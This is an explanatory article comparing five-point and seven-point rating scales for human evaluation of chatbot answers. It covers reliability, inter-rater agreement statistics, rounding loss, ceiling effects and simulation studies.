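# Five-point and seven-point rating scales: reliability, speed and the human evaluation of model outputs

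## What a rating scale measures and what reliability means

A rating scale is an ordered set of options from which a person picks one to record a judgement, such as how strongly they agree with a statement or how good they think an essay is. Psychologists and survey researchers have used such scales for about a century, and developers of AI systems now use them to collect people's judgements of the text their models produce. A team that wants people to score several hundred chatbot answers for helpfulness, quickly and at low cost, has to choose between a scale from 1 to 5 and a scale from 1 to 7. Choosing among five options should take less thought, but seven options allow finer distinctions, and the usual objection to five is that the scores will be less reliable.

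In a comparison of rating scales, Colman and colleagues note that most attitude and opinion measures have either five or seven categories. They credit Symonds with first suggesting, in 1924, that reliability is best with seven. Most modern questionnaires derive from the attitude scale that the American psychologist Rensis Likert published in 1932, which had five categories, from "strongly approve" to "strongly disapprove".

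### Items, sums and labels

Likert's name is used for both items and scales. A Likert item is a single statement or question with a short, ordered set of answers, such as "The reply answered my question" with options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A Likert scale, in the strict sense, is the sum or average of several such items about the same attribute. For example, *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* (van Bebber, Wigman and colleagues, 2019) examined a distress scale with sixteen items. Each item is about how often the respondent had a certain symptom in the past week, with five answers from "No" to "Very often or constantly". Items are scored from 0 to 4, so a respondent's total can range from 0 to 64. A person who rates one chatbot answer for helpfulness on a five-point scale can give only five different scores, so we can't assume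 that findings about sums also apply to single ratings.

A scale can label every category in words, or show numbers with words only at the two ends. Either way the scores are ordinal, as Tinsley and Weiss (1975) explain in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, a guide for researchers in counselling psychology. A 4 is higher than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Anyone who averages ratings treats the steps as equal. Tinsley and Weiss accept this practice but warn that grossly unequal steps can distort the results. Longer scales are also harder to label, because a designer who goes from five labelled options to seven must find two more phrases, usually "slightly agree" and "slightly disagree", that raters can tell apart from their neighbours.

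### Reliability as a share of variance

Scores for a hundred chatbot answers will vary. Some of the variation exists because some answers really are better than others. The rest is error: a rater skims a paragraph, or hesitates between 3 and 4 and picks one more or less at random. Reliability is the share of the variation that comes from real differences:

reliability = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of error)

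A reliability of 1 means that none of the variance in scores is error, 0 means that all of it is, and 0.5 means that error and true differences contribute equally. Matheson (2019), in *We need to talk about reliability*, quotes a common rule of thumb that questionnaires should have a reliability of at least 0.7 for basic research and at least 0.9 where important decisions depend on the scores. Even at 0.9, the typical error of a single score is almost a third of the standard deviation of all the scores.

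Because reliability is a ratio, it depends on the things people rate as much as on the scale. Matheson gives the example of a bathroom scale, which will always show that a brick weighs more than a feather but is useless for finding small differences between bricks from the same factory. Similarly, the same raters, working just as carefully, can look very reliable when they rate a mixture of excellent and broken answers, and unreliable when they rate two strong models whose answers are nearly all good. A fair comparison of five-point and seven-point scales therefore has to use both scales to rate the same things.

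### Three ways to estimate it

Researchers can't observe the true values, so they estimate reliability by repeating the measurement. The errors they can detect depend on what they repeat.

Researchers test internal consistency by asking the same question in different words. The usual index, Cronbach's alpha, rises with the correlations between the items of a questionnaire and with the number of items. Researchers can calculate it after one sitting; van Bebber and colleagues report 0.90 for the distress scale. Errors specific to one item, such as those caused by a confusing phrase, lower alpha. Errors that push all of a person's answers the same way do not, and a habit of ticking high options (one source of what psychologists call method variance) even raises it. Researchers cannot calculate alpha for a single helpfulness rating because it requires more than one item.

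Test-retest reliability is the correlation between scores from the same people on two occasions. Van Bebber and colleagues cite a value of 0.80 for a neuroticism scale of twelve five-point items. This method detects the effects of passing moods, which alpha cannot, but it counts real change as error and remembered answers as consistency. Tinsley and Weiss consider it unsuitable for showing that different raters agree, because three raters could disagree completely and still show high test-retest reliability if each repeated their earlier ratings. They add that memory is especially likely to distort the result when the material stays the same, as a recorded interview does. The same problem arises when raters judge a stored chatbot answer twice.

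Inter-rater reliability measures how closely different people's ratings of the same objects agree. Personal taste and carelessness lower it, and it is the form of reliability that matters most to the team with the chatbot answers. It doesn't reveal errors that the raters share. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two observers of the same event can hold the same prejudice and both be wrong. For example, if every rater mistakes a confident tone for accuracy, their ratings will agree very well.

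### Two raters and six answers

Several statistics describe how well raters agree, and they can give very different impressions of the same data. Suppose two people score six answers from 1 to 5:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The two raters give the same score to two of the six answers, so exact agreement is only 33%. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between their scores is still high, at 0.93, because Rater B is more generous, usually by one point, and correlation ignores a difference of that kind.

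Exact agreement has another weakness, which is that raters sometimes agree by luck. Most of the statistics that correct for this fit one formula:

agreement beyond chance = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Cohen's kappa treats every mismatch as equally bad. Here the raters disagree on four of the six answers, a rate of 0.67. If each rater kept the same set of scores but assigned them to answers at random, the expected rate would be 0.78. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.67/0.78, or 0.14, so the raters agree only slightly more than they would by chance.

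Weighted kappa penalizes a mismatch more the further apart the two scores are. In the quadratic version, the penalty is the square of the distance. All four mismatches in the example are one point wide, so the average observed penalty is still 0.67, but random pairing would produce an average penalty of 3.33. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.67/3.33 = 0.80.

Krippendorff's alpha (no relation to Cronbach's) uses the same formula but estimates chance from the scores of all the raters together. Krippendorff (2011) shows in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* that it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits studies in which each person sees only part of the material. The user has to define how large each disagreement is. For the six answers, alpha is 0.20 if all mismatches count equally and 0.80 if the penalty is the squared distance. The gap is smaller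 in Krippendorff's own example, where four observers apply five values to twelve units. Alpha is 0.743 when the values are treated as unordered labels, 0.815 when they are treated as ranks and 0.849 when they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

The intraclass correlation estimates the reliability ratio directly, as the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the objects. The version that measures consistency ignores Rater B's greater generosity and gives 0.92, while the version that measures absolute agreement counts it as error and gives 0.83. According to Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, a higher value for consistency than for absolute agreement is a sign of systematic bias between raters.

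| Statistic | How it treats a difference between raters | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | any difference is a miss | 0.33 |
| Cohen's kappa | any difference is a miss, corrected for chance | 0.14 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, categories as names | any difference is a miss, corrected for chance | 0.20 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | squared distance, corrected for chance | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, evenly spaced | squared distance, corrected for chance | 0.80 |
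| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | generosity counts as error | 0.83 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | generosity ignored | 0.92 |
| Pearson correlation | generosity and spread ignored | 0.93 |

The coefficients fall in the same order on real data, usually with smaller gaps. *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021) describes two observers who rated one teacher on 35 items with four categories. Unweighted kappa was 0.61, quadratic kappa 0.77, the consistency version of the intraclass correlation 0.81 and the Pearson correlation 0.83. Across the paper's datasets, quadratic kappa and the correlations often led to the same conclusion, so the choice that matters most is whether to use a coefficient that gives credit for near misses.

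Whether generosity should count as error depends on how the scores are used. Tinsley and Weiss would ignore it when the same raters score everything and the researcher uses their average, but would count it when different raters score different objects. In their invented example, three judges rank ten counsellors identically, but their scores are always spaced two points apart. The intraclass correlation is 1.00 if the researcher ignores these differences in level and 0.18 if the researcher counts them as error. When a team compares two models and every rater scores both, it can ignore generosity because it cancels out of the comparison. If one group of raters scores the first model and another group scores the second, a generous group can make its model look better than it is.

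Tinsley and Weiss also give an example of the opposite problem, in which three judges rate ten counsellors using only the scores 3, 4 and 5 on a nine-point scale. Their ratings are within one point of each other for seven counsellors and within two points for all ten, yet the intraclass correlation is about zero because the ratings barely differ from one counsellor to another. Low reliability of this kind may mean that the objects being rated are much alike, or that the judges did not use the scale properly. Tinsley and Weiss suggest having the judges rate a second, more varied sample to find out which.

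### How extra categories change the figures

Exact agreement tends to fall when a scale gets longer, even if the raters are no worse, partly because fewer ratings match by chance. Artstein and Poesio calculate that two people who choose at random will agree half the time with two categories and a third of the time with three. By the same reasoning, two such people would agree 20% of the time with five categories and 14% with seven.

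Narrower categories also separate judgements that are close together. Suppose two raters judge quality on a line from 0 to 100, and their judgements always lie 8 units apart. Either rater is equally likely to be the higher one, and each pair of judgements is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line. With five equal categories, a boundary falls between the two judgements 35% of the time, so the raters agree on 65% of answers. With seven, they agree on only 48%. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement but still treats a near miss as a complete miss, so it drops from 0.56 to 0.39. Quadratic kappa rises from 0.90 to 0.93.

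Brenner and Kliebsch (1996), in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, found that quadratic kappa should increase with the number of categories under a wide range of conditions, while linear kappa, whose penalty grows in proportion to the distance between ratings, is less sensitive. A team that tried both scales on the same raters could therefore choose five points because exact agreement was higher, or seven because quadratic kappa was higher, without learning anything about how well the raters judge.

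Unused categories can distort some chance corrections, which assume that raters who guess would use every category equally often. Artstein and Poesio warn that a researcher can inflate one such coefficient, S, by adding options that no rater would choose. When raters avoid the ends of a seven-point scale, Tinsley and Weiss recommend calculating chance agreement as if the scale had only five or six points.

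### Pooling items and pooling raters

Much of the research on scale length concerns self-report, in which people answer questions about themselves. The researcher compares people by combining each person's answers to several items into a score. When people rate outside objects, the researcher compares the objects and combines the ratings that different people gave each one. In *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park*, for example, several people rated each chimpanzee on 24 traits. For each trait, the researchers estimated the reliability of a single rater and of the average of all the raters. They remark that research on human personality has seldom examined agreement between raters item by item, partly because so much of it relies on self-report. Model evaluation resembles the chimpanzee study because people rate chatbot answers rather than themselves.

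The difference matters when someone habitually chooses high numbers. In self-report, that person gets a high score, and nothing in the data distinguishes the habit from the trait. If the same person rates fifty chatbot answers, all fifty scores go up together and their order stays the same.

It also affects how much averaging there is. Sixteen items smooth out a lot of error. A chatbot answer may get one rating, or three. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of m ratings when a single rating has reliability r:

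reliability of the average = mr / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If one rating has a reliability of 0.40, the average of three has a reliability of 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. A second rater adds 0.17, but a tenth adds only 0.01. Tinsley and Weiss cite three studies from the 1930s in which the formula accurately predicted the improvement. It assumes that the raters are about equally reliable and that their errors are independent, so its estimate is too high when they share a bias. The same formula applies to the items of a questionnaire. A team with a fixed budget can use it to calculate how many extra raters would make up for any reliability lost by using a shorter scale.

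### Criterion validity

Criterion validity is the correlation between scores and an independent measure of what they are supposed to measure. For helpfulness ratings, that measure might be whether users solved their problem. Reliability limits how high the correlation can go. Matheson gives a formula in which the expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If true helpfulness correlates 0.60 with solved problems, and the team records solved problems without error, ratings with a reliability of 0.64 will show a correlation of about 0.48.

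## How much information coarse categories lose

A rater may feel that a chatbot answer falls between "good" and "very good", but slightly nearer to "good". On a five-point scale, the rater has to choose "good" and drop the rest of the judgement. To estimate how much information this loses, we can treat the judgement as a position on a continuous line and the rating as that position rounded to the nearest of k categories. We also assume that raters make no extra mistakes on a longer scale, so any difference between five and seven points comes from rounding alone.

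Engineers faced the same problem when they began to digitize continuous signals. Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, calculated how much of a normally distributed signal is lost by rounding it to a fixed number of levels. The loss is the average squared rounding error as a share of the signal's variance.

| Categories | Variance lost, best placement | Variance lost, even spacing |
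|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| 6 | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| 7 | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| 9 | 2.8% | 3.1% |

Going from three categories to five recovers 11% of the variance. Going from five to seven recovers less than 4%, and from seven to nine less than 2%. Numbering the categories from 1 to 5, which spaces them evenly, loses little extra information. However, five categories lose as little as 8% of the variance only if raters spread their ratings widely. With the best placement of the categories, about 30% of judgements fall in the middle one, 24% in each of its neighbours and 11% at each end.

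### From lost variance to a lower correlation

Reliability depends on how well two sets of ratings agree, and rounding affects both sets. Let X be a rater's judgement, with variance 1, and let R be the rating. Let each category's value be the average of the judgements that fall in it, which Max showed to be a condition of the best placement. Let L be the share of variance lost to rounding.

1. Within each category the rounding errors average zero, so they don't correlate with R. The variance of X is then the variance of R plus L, which means that R has variance 1 − L.
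2. For the same reason, the covariance of X and R is also 1 − L. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of √(1 − L) between judgement and rating. That is 0.96 with five categories and 0.98 with seven.
3. Now take two raters whose unrounded judgements correlate at ρ. Each rating equals (1 − L) times that rater's judgement, plus a remainder that correlates with neither rater's judgement. If the two remainders are also unrelated, the covariance of the ratings is (1 − L)²ρ. Each rating has variance 1 − L, so their correlation is (1 − L)ρ.

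In other words, each rater's rounding multiplies the correlation by √(1 − L), and two raters together multiply it by 1 − L.

The remainders are in fact slightly related, because two raters with nearly the same judgement tend to round it in the same direction. For normal judgements and symmetrical categories, this adds at most Lρ³ to the correlation between their ratings. A true correlation of 0.50 therefore becomes 0.46 to 0.47 with five categories and about 0.48 with seven, so using five points instead of seven lowers the correlation by about 0.02. If the two raters are equally good, the correlation between their ratings is also the reliability of a single rating.

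Aguinis, Pierce and Culpepper (2009), in *Scale Coarseness as a Methodological Artifact*, report a larger loss. They use correction factors from a 1940 textbook, 0.943 for a variable with five categories and 0.970 for one with seven. A true correlation of 0.50 shrinks to 0.44 when both variables have five categories, and to 0.47 when both have seven. These figures differ from Max's because the category boundaries are in different places. The textbook factors are based on equal slices of the range from three standard deviations below the mean to three above it, so with five categories about 45% of judgements fall in the middle and fewer than 4% at each end. Raters who save 1 and 5 for extraordinary cases will produce ratings of this kind, and the correlation will shrink by 11% instead of 8%.

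Data from people who used both scales fit the rounding model fairly well. If people rounded the same judgement once to five categories and once to seven, the two sets of ratings would correlate at about 0.95. In *Comparing Rating Scales of Different Lengths* (Colman, Norris and Preston, 1997), 227 people used both scales to rate a shop, restaurant or transport company. Their ratings correlated at 0.92 for one aspect of the business and 0.88 for another, promptness. Both scales were in one questionnaire, though, so respondents may have remembered their earlier answers.

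Aguinis and colleagues also argue that averaging can't restore the lost information, because on a five-point scale people whose true positions are 3.7 and 4.4 will both choose 4 on every similar item. This is true if each person's judgement is the same each time. Different raters, however, seldom judge an answer identically. If their judgements of two answers centre on 3.7 and 4.4, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, some will round up and others down, and the average ratings will approach 3.7 and 4.3. Disagreement between raters makes a single rating less reliable, but it also allows an average to recover much of what rounding removed.

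### Unused categories and ceilings

These losses are calculated for raters who use the whole scale. Raters who avoid both ends of a five-point scale use only three categories, which loses at least 19% of the variance and lowers a true correlation of 0.50 to about 0.41 at best. On a seven-point scale, the same raters would still use five categories, and the correlation could stay as high as 0.46. This raises the advantage of seven points from 0.02 to 0.05, so avoidance of the extremes is a stronger reason to use seven points than rounding is.

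Better wording may also help. Bingham and Freyd (1926), in *Procedures in employment psychology*, advised designers of five-step scales to word the second and fourth steps closer in meaning to the middle step than to the extremes. Someone slightly above average then gets a 4 instead of a 3, and the ratings spread out.

Merging categories after people have answered has a similar effect to leaving them unused, and the loss falls mainly on the people or objects that the merged categories would have separated. For example, users of the distress questionnaire that van Bebber and colleagues studied usually merge the top three of its five answers, "regularly", "often" and "very often or constantly", into one. This lowered the scale's correlations with related measures by less than 0.02. But for people with medium or high distress, the patients who mattered most, it raised the standard error by 0.10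 to 0.25 on a scale where people's standard deviation is about 1.

Ratings of good chatbots raise the opposite problem, because most answers may deserve a high score. Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 is divided into equal categories, and judgements of quality have a standard deviation of 20. Some judgements go past 100, since one excellent answer can still be better than another, but the rater can only give them the top score. Suppose also that two raters' judgements correlate at 0.50 before rounding. The table shows what happens as the average answer improves.

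| Average judgement | Top score, five points | Correlation, five points | Top score, seven points | Correlation, seven points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% of answers | 0.46 | 4% of answers | 0.48 |
| 80 | 50% | 0.41 | 39% | 0.44 |
| 90 | 69% | 0.37 | 58% | 0.41 |

The gap between the scales doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, but the ceiling matters more than the choice of scale. With an average of 90, a seven-point scale gives 0.41, while a five-point scale whose labels put the average answer in the middle would give 0.46. A team whose models produce mostly good answers would therefore gain more from a scale with several grades of "good" than from two extra points spread over the whole range. The loss in real ratings may be larger than the table shows, because uniformly good answers also differ less in true quality.

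Correlations are harder to correct when scores are skewed. Aguinis and colleagues report that their correction remains accurate under severe skew unless a variable has only two categories. In the last row of the table, however, the five-point scale is close to having only two, "5" and "less than 5". Their correction factors would raise its correlation only from 0.37 to about 0.42, well below the true 0.50.

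### How Symonds arrived at seven

In a model with rounding alone, more categories are always better, so the model can't identify an ideal number without another criterion. In 1924 the American psychologist Percival Symonds supplied one by deciding how much loss of reliability was acceptable. He would accept a drop from 0.91 to 0.90, and wanted to know which drops at lower levels were equally serious. Pemberton quotes this rule in *A Technique For Determining the Optimum Rating Scale of Opinion Measures*.

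Symonds compared drops in reliability (r) using the coefficient of alienation, √(1 − r²). This is the typical error in predicting one set of scores from another, as a fraction of the error from guessing the average every time. It rises by 0.021 when r falls from 0.91 to 0.90, and also when r falls from 0.535 to 0.50. A researcher can therefore accept a larger drop in reliability when reliability is already low.

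Seven follows if ratings have a reliability of about 0.5. With the equal-slice factors that Aguinis and colleagues use, a reliability of 0.535 becomes 0.503 with seven categories, just inside the limit, and 0.493 with six, just outside it. The answer changes with the starting reliability and with the placement of the categories:

| Reliability before rounding | Lowest acceptable | Categories needed, equal slices | Categories needed, best placement |
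|---|---|---|---|
| 0.361 | 0.30 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.446 | 0.40 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.535 | 0.50 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.627 | 0.60 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.721 | 0.70 | 11 | 9 |

Some of these decisions are narrow. Five equal slices, at 0.446, miss the limit by only 0.003. By Symonds's rule, then, seven categories suit raters of middling reliability, five can be enough for less reliable raters, and more reliable raters would need more than seven. The tolerance is also arbitrary, as Symonds admitted. *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000) reports that Champney and Marshall disputed the figure in 1939 and recommended finer scales.

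Pemberton applied the rule to opinions about legislation. About 450 students, split equally among four scales, rated twenty proposals, such as a national sales tax, and rated them again two days later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings, calculated from five of the proposals, was 0.75 for five points, 0.82 for seven, 0.79 for nine and 0.80 for eleven. Rounding doesn't explain this pattern. If seven points gave 0.82, five should have given 0.78 or 0.79, and nine and eleven should have given slightly more than 0.82. The small dip after seven could be chance, or people may have used the longer scales less consistently.

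### Identifying tones and judging quality

Research on perception provides another argument for seven categories. In an influential 1956 article, the psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments in which people had to identify stimuli such as tones by assigning each one a number. According to Preston and Colman, Miller concluded that people can distinguish about seven levels, plus or minus two. Others inferred that adding categories to a rating scale beyond about seven would gain little or nothing.

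Miller measured performance in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among k equally likely options carries log₂ k bits, which is 2.32 for five options and 2.81 for seven. Listeners identifying tones by pitch reached a limit of about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying about six tones without error. Five categories are just below that limit and seven just above it. Ratings carry less than the maximum because people don't use all the options equally often. With Max's best placement, five categories carry 2.20 bits and seven carry 2.65.

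In 1960, the American psychologist Wendell Garner suggested that scales transmit the most information when they have more than 20 categories, according to Preston and Colman. Aguinis and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that people can make much finer distinctions than a Likert item allows.

A limit on how many tones people can identify doesn't tell us how many categories a rater of quality can use. Viswanathan and Sudman (1992), in *Maximum Versus Meaningful Discrimination in Scale Responses*, repeat an objection from Cox's review, *The Optimal Number of Response Alternatives for a Scale*, that the tone experiments concerned perception, not memory, and called for absolute judgements. The tones differ in only one respect, and a listener has to name each one without hearing another for comparison. Chatbot answers differ in accuracy, organization, pleasantness and completeness, and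 a rater can reread an answer and compare it with the instructions and with other answers. Also, calling tone 6 "tone 7" is a mistake, but a rater who gives 6 to an answer that deserves 7 has still told the team that the answer is good.

Raters of quality seldom come near Miller's limit. For normally distributed judgements, one judgement carries −½ log₂(1 − reliability) bits of information about true quality, or half a bit at a reliability of 0.50. To convey 2.32 bits, the full capacity of a five-point scale, a rater would need a reliability of 0.96. Error in the judgement therefore limits an ordinary rating more than the number of options does.

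Viswanathan and Sudman also question whether people should make every distinction they are able to make. For example, shoppers who think of the calorie content of breakfast cereals only as "high" or "low" may still sort cereals reliably on a five-point scale, but the difference between a 4 and a 5 need not affect what they buy. To test whether such habits influence ratings, they had people sort products into as many groups as they liked along various dimensions, then collected ratings of the same products on scales of different lengths. People used fewer scale points on the dimensions where sorting had produced fewer groups, and a third study confirmed the result. A longer scale could therefore be more reliable and yet a poorer measure of the differences people care about. If users of a chatbot see answers only as useless, usable or good, a team should be cautious about reading much into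 a half-point difference on a seven-point scale.

### Signal and noise

Cox's 1980 review covers 80 years of work on scale length. It distinguishes stimulus-centred scales, used to rate outside objects, from subject-centred scales, used to compare the people who answer. Viswanathan and Sudman note that the number of categories should be chosen more carefully for stimulus-centred scales, because subject-centred ones usually combine several items.

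Van Bebber and colleagues describe the central idea of the review as a balance between signal and noise. More categories let raters express finer differences, which is signal, but they also add random error if raters use them inconsistently. For example, a rater may hesitate between "agree" and "slightly agree" and choose differently each time, or two raters may understand the labels differently. The balance varies with the question and the rater, and Cox concluded that no single number of categories is right in all circumstances. The review does advise that two or three options are too few, that more than nine bring no benefit, and that an odd number is preferable where a neutral answer makes sense. It also stresses clear instructions and labels.

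In the rounding model, a small increase in noise could cancel the advantage of seven categories over five. If raters have a reliability of 0.50 before rounding, seven well-placed categories preserve 95.6% of it and five preserve 92.0%. The two scales would be equally reliable if using seven categories increased the error variance by about 8%, and any larger increase would make five more reliable. For raters with a reliability of 0.80, the error variance would have to rise by about 20%. Finding out whether longer scales add that much error requires data from people, although some simulations build in an assumption about it.

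## What simulations show

A simulation replaces the raters with random numbers. The researcher decides how accurate the imaginary raters are and how they use the scale, and a computer works out how reliable their ratings would be with different numbers of categories. Most simulations of scale length follow five steps:

1. Draw a true score for each imaginary person or object, usually from a normal distribution.
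2. Add random error to turn the true score into a judgement, with new error for each item or rater.
3. Cut the judgements into k categories.
4. Calculate reliability, either by comparing the ratings with each other or by comparing them with the true scores.
5. Repeat the process, often a hundred times or more, and average the results.

A simulation could give 1,000 imaginary chatbot answers true quality scores with a standard deviation of 1, then add random errors with the same standard deviation for each of two raters. The raters' judgements would correlate at about 0.50. Sorting the same judgements into five categories would lower the correlation to 0.46 or 0.47, and sorting them into seven would lower it to about 0.48, as the rounding model predicts.

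In an experiment, nobody knows the true scores, and people who use both scales may remember their earlier answers. Simulations avoid both problems, and they can handle skewed ratings and long questionnaires that are awkward to analyze with algebra. But simulated raters do only what the researcher has programmed, so the conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions in steps 2 and 3.

### Questionnaires with many items

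Lissitz and Green ran the first simulation of this kind in 1975, according to Weng (2004), in *Factors Affecting Correction for Attenuation With Likert-Type Rating Scales*. They varied the number of categories and how strongly the items were related, and calculated Cronbach's alpha, test-retest reliability and the squared correlation between ratings and true scores. Jenkins and Taber used the same design in 1977 but also varied the number of items and the accuracy of each judgement. In both simulations reliability stopped rising at about five categories, and both pairs concluded that five were enough.

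Weng objects that both simulations had equal numbers of people choosing each category, which seldom happens in real data. Jenkins and Taber acknowledged this limitation, but it probably didn't affect the result much. If judgements are normally distributed and people use all the categories equally, the squared correlation between judgement and rating is 0.89 with five categories and 0.92 with seven. With Max's best placement, the figures are 0.92 and 0.96. Equal use therefore makes the gain from two extra categories only slightly smaller.

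A better explanation is that adding up items shrinks the gain from using seven categories instead of five. Suppose a single item has a reliability of 0.46 with five categories and 0.48 with seven. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a questionnaire of ten such items has a reliability of 0.895 with five and 0.902 with seven, so the difference falls from 0.02 to 0.007. A researcher could reasonably call that no gain, but someone who collects one rating per chatbot answer would still gain the full 0.02.

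Later simulations used more realistic distributions. Bandalos and Enders (1996), in *The Effects of Nonnormality and Number of Response Categories on Reliability*, gave the ratings the same distribution shape as the underlying trait. Reliability was higher the more closely the two shapes matched, and the gains from extra categories stopped at five or seven. Weng summarizes a series of simulations that also varied the distribution of ratings. Alpha depended mainly on the number of items and how strongly they were related, while test-retest reliability depended mainly on the accuracy of the judgements. The number of categories affected the squared correlation with true scores less than accuracy and the number of items did.

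Researchers who recommend four to seven categories often rely on *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity* by Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008). The paper simulated answers to 30 items with two to nine options, in samples of 50 to 500 people, with correlations between the items ranging from 0.2 to 0.9. Reliability was lower with fewer than four options and scarcely improved from seven onwards. The paper calls four to seven options the optimum, but reliability kept rising up to nine, in smaller and smaller steps, as Lewis and Sauro point out in *Do Too Many Response Options Confuse People*.

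With 30 items, using seven categories instead of five barely raises reliability. Even at the lowest correlation, 0.2, the rounding model and the Spearman-Brown formula give an alpha of about 0.871 for five categories and 0.876 for seven, and the difference is smaller at higher correlations. The advice to use four to seven categories is therefore sensible for a long questionnaire, but it is little help in deciding how many options a single rating needs.

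Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough*, show the effect of questionnaire length directly. They generated responses on a continuous line, then cut the line into 3 to 20 categories of equal width. Each response was therefore the same judgement on every scale, apart from the rounding. They repeated this 100 times for each combination of scale, questionnaire length and sample size, and estimated reliability with a statistical model that can handle both categories and continuous responses. With samples of 200 people, the results were:

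| Items | Three points | Five points | Seven points | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.810 | 0.840 | 0.848 | 0.856 |
| 21 | 0.904 | 0.922 | 0.926 | 0.931 |
| 41 | 0.951 | 0.960 | 0.963 | 0.965 |
| 61 | 0.967 | 0.974 | 0.975 | 0.977 |

Going from five points to seven added 0.008 with 11 items and only 0.001 with 61. Larger samples barely changed this pattern.

Running the Spearman-Brown formula backwards on the 11-item questionnaire gives a rough estimate of a single item's reliability: about 0.32 with five points, 0.34 with seven and 0.35 on a continuous line. These figures are very close to what rounding alone would produce. Adding a twelfth five-point item would raise the questionnaire's reliability from 0.840 to about 0.851, a larger gain than switching the 11 items to seven points would bring.

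### Agreement held constant

The simulation closest to model evaluation concerns raters rather than questionnaire items. In *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories on Levels of Interrater Reliability*, Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer (1985) asked how many categories a clinical rating scale should have when nothing else is known about the best number. They thought earlier simulations had used too few repetitions, only 100 per condition, and noted that most studies had measured internal consistency or correlation rather than agreement. They therefore simulated two raters judging 200 cases on scales of 2 to 100 points, with 10,000 repetitions per condition, and measured agreement with a version of the intraclass correlation that is equivalent to quadratic weighted kappa.

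In simulations by Cicchetti and colleagues, inter-rater reliability rose steeply as the number of categories increased to seven, then barely changed. When the raters agreed exactly on 60% of cases and neither was more generous, reliability was 0.54 with seven categories and 0.59 with 100. They concluded that researchers lose the most reliability with two categories, a moderate amount with three to six, and very little with about seven.

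However, these simulations fixed the rate of exact agreement in advance, at 30%, 50%, 60% or 70%, whatever the number of categories, instead of simulating judgements and then cutting them into categories. Two raters could therefore match exactly on 60% of cases whether they used a two-point or a 100-point scale. The simulations also fixed how often one rater gave the higher score when the two disagreed.

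This means the results can be worked out by hand. Let p be the rate of exact agreement and k the number of categories. Suppose that raters use all categories equally often, and that when they disagree, every pair of different categories is equally likely.

1. Let D be the average penalty for a disagreement, taken over all pairs of different categories.
2. The raters disagree on a share 1 − p of cases, so the average observed penalty is (1 − p)D.
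3. Raters who chose at random would disagree on (k − 1)/k of cases, so the penalty expected by chance is D(k − 1)/k.
4. Agreement beyond chance is 1 minus the first penalty divided by the second. D cancels, which leaves 1 − (1 − p)k/(k − 1), or (pk − 1)/(k − 1).

The formula gives these values:

| Categories | 50% exact agreement | 60% exact agreement | 70% exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
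| 3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

For 60% agreement, the formula gives 0.53 at seven categories and 0.60 at 100, within 0.01 of the printed 0.54 and 0.59. It also explains why Cicchetti and colleagues found the largest jump between two and three categories, and why some of their two-category results were not statistically significant. With two categories and 50% agreement, the formula gives zero, because raters who guess would agree half the time.

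The rise in reliability therefore comes from the correction for chance. The formula can be rewritten as p − (1 − p)/(k − 1), where the second term is the deduction for chance agreement. With 60% agreement, the deduction is 0.40 for two categories, 0.10 for five, 0.07 for seven and less than 0.01 for 100. It halves whenever k − 1 doubles, with no abrupt change at seven. Because D cancels, the result is the same for every set of penalties. Brenner and Kliebsch found linear kappa less sensitive than quadratic kappa to the number of categories, but under these assumptions the two would rise by the same amount.

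The simulated raters also behave unlike real ones. On a 100-point scale, they give identical scores in 60% of cases, but when they disagree, their scores are 34 points apart on average. Real raters would rarely choose the same number, but their scores would often be close.

Real raters would have to judge more precisely to keep the same rate of exact agreement on a longer scale. In the earlier example, two raters' judgements always lay 8 units apart on a line from 0 to 100. For them to agree exactly on 60% of answers, that gap would have to be 9.1 units with five equal categories, 6.3 with seven and 0.4 with 100.

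Cicchetti and colleagues limited their advice to scales with an underlying continuum and to researchers who have no other information about the right number of categories. Even within those limits, the simulation can't show that raters judge better with seven options than with five, because its designers decided beforehand how often the raters would agree. Running many more repetitions made the averages more exact but couldn't correct this. The result is therefore not evidence for using seven points to rate chatbot answers.

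### Error that grows with the number of options

In the questionnaire simulations, the accuracy of a judgement doesn't depend on the number of categories, so a longer scale can't do harm, but it may when real people do the rating. Lozano and colleagues warn that a scale should not have more options than respondents can tell apart, because people who struggle to choose may introduce new errors. Their own simulation did not show this effect.

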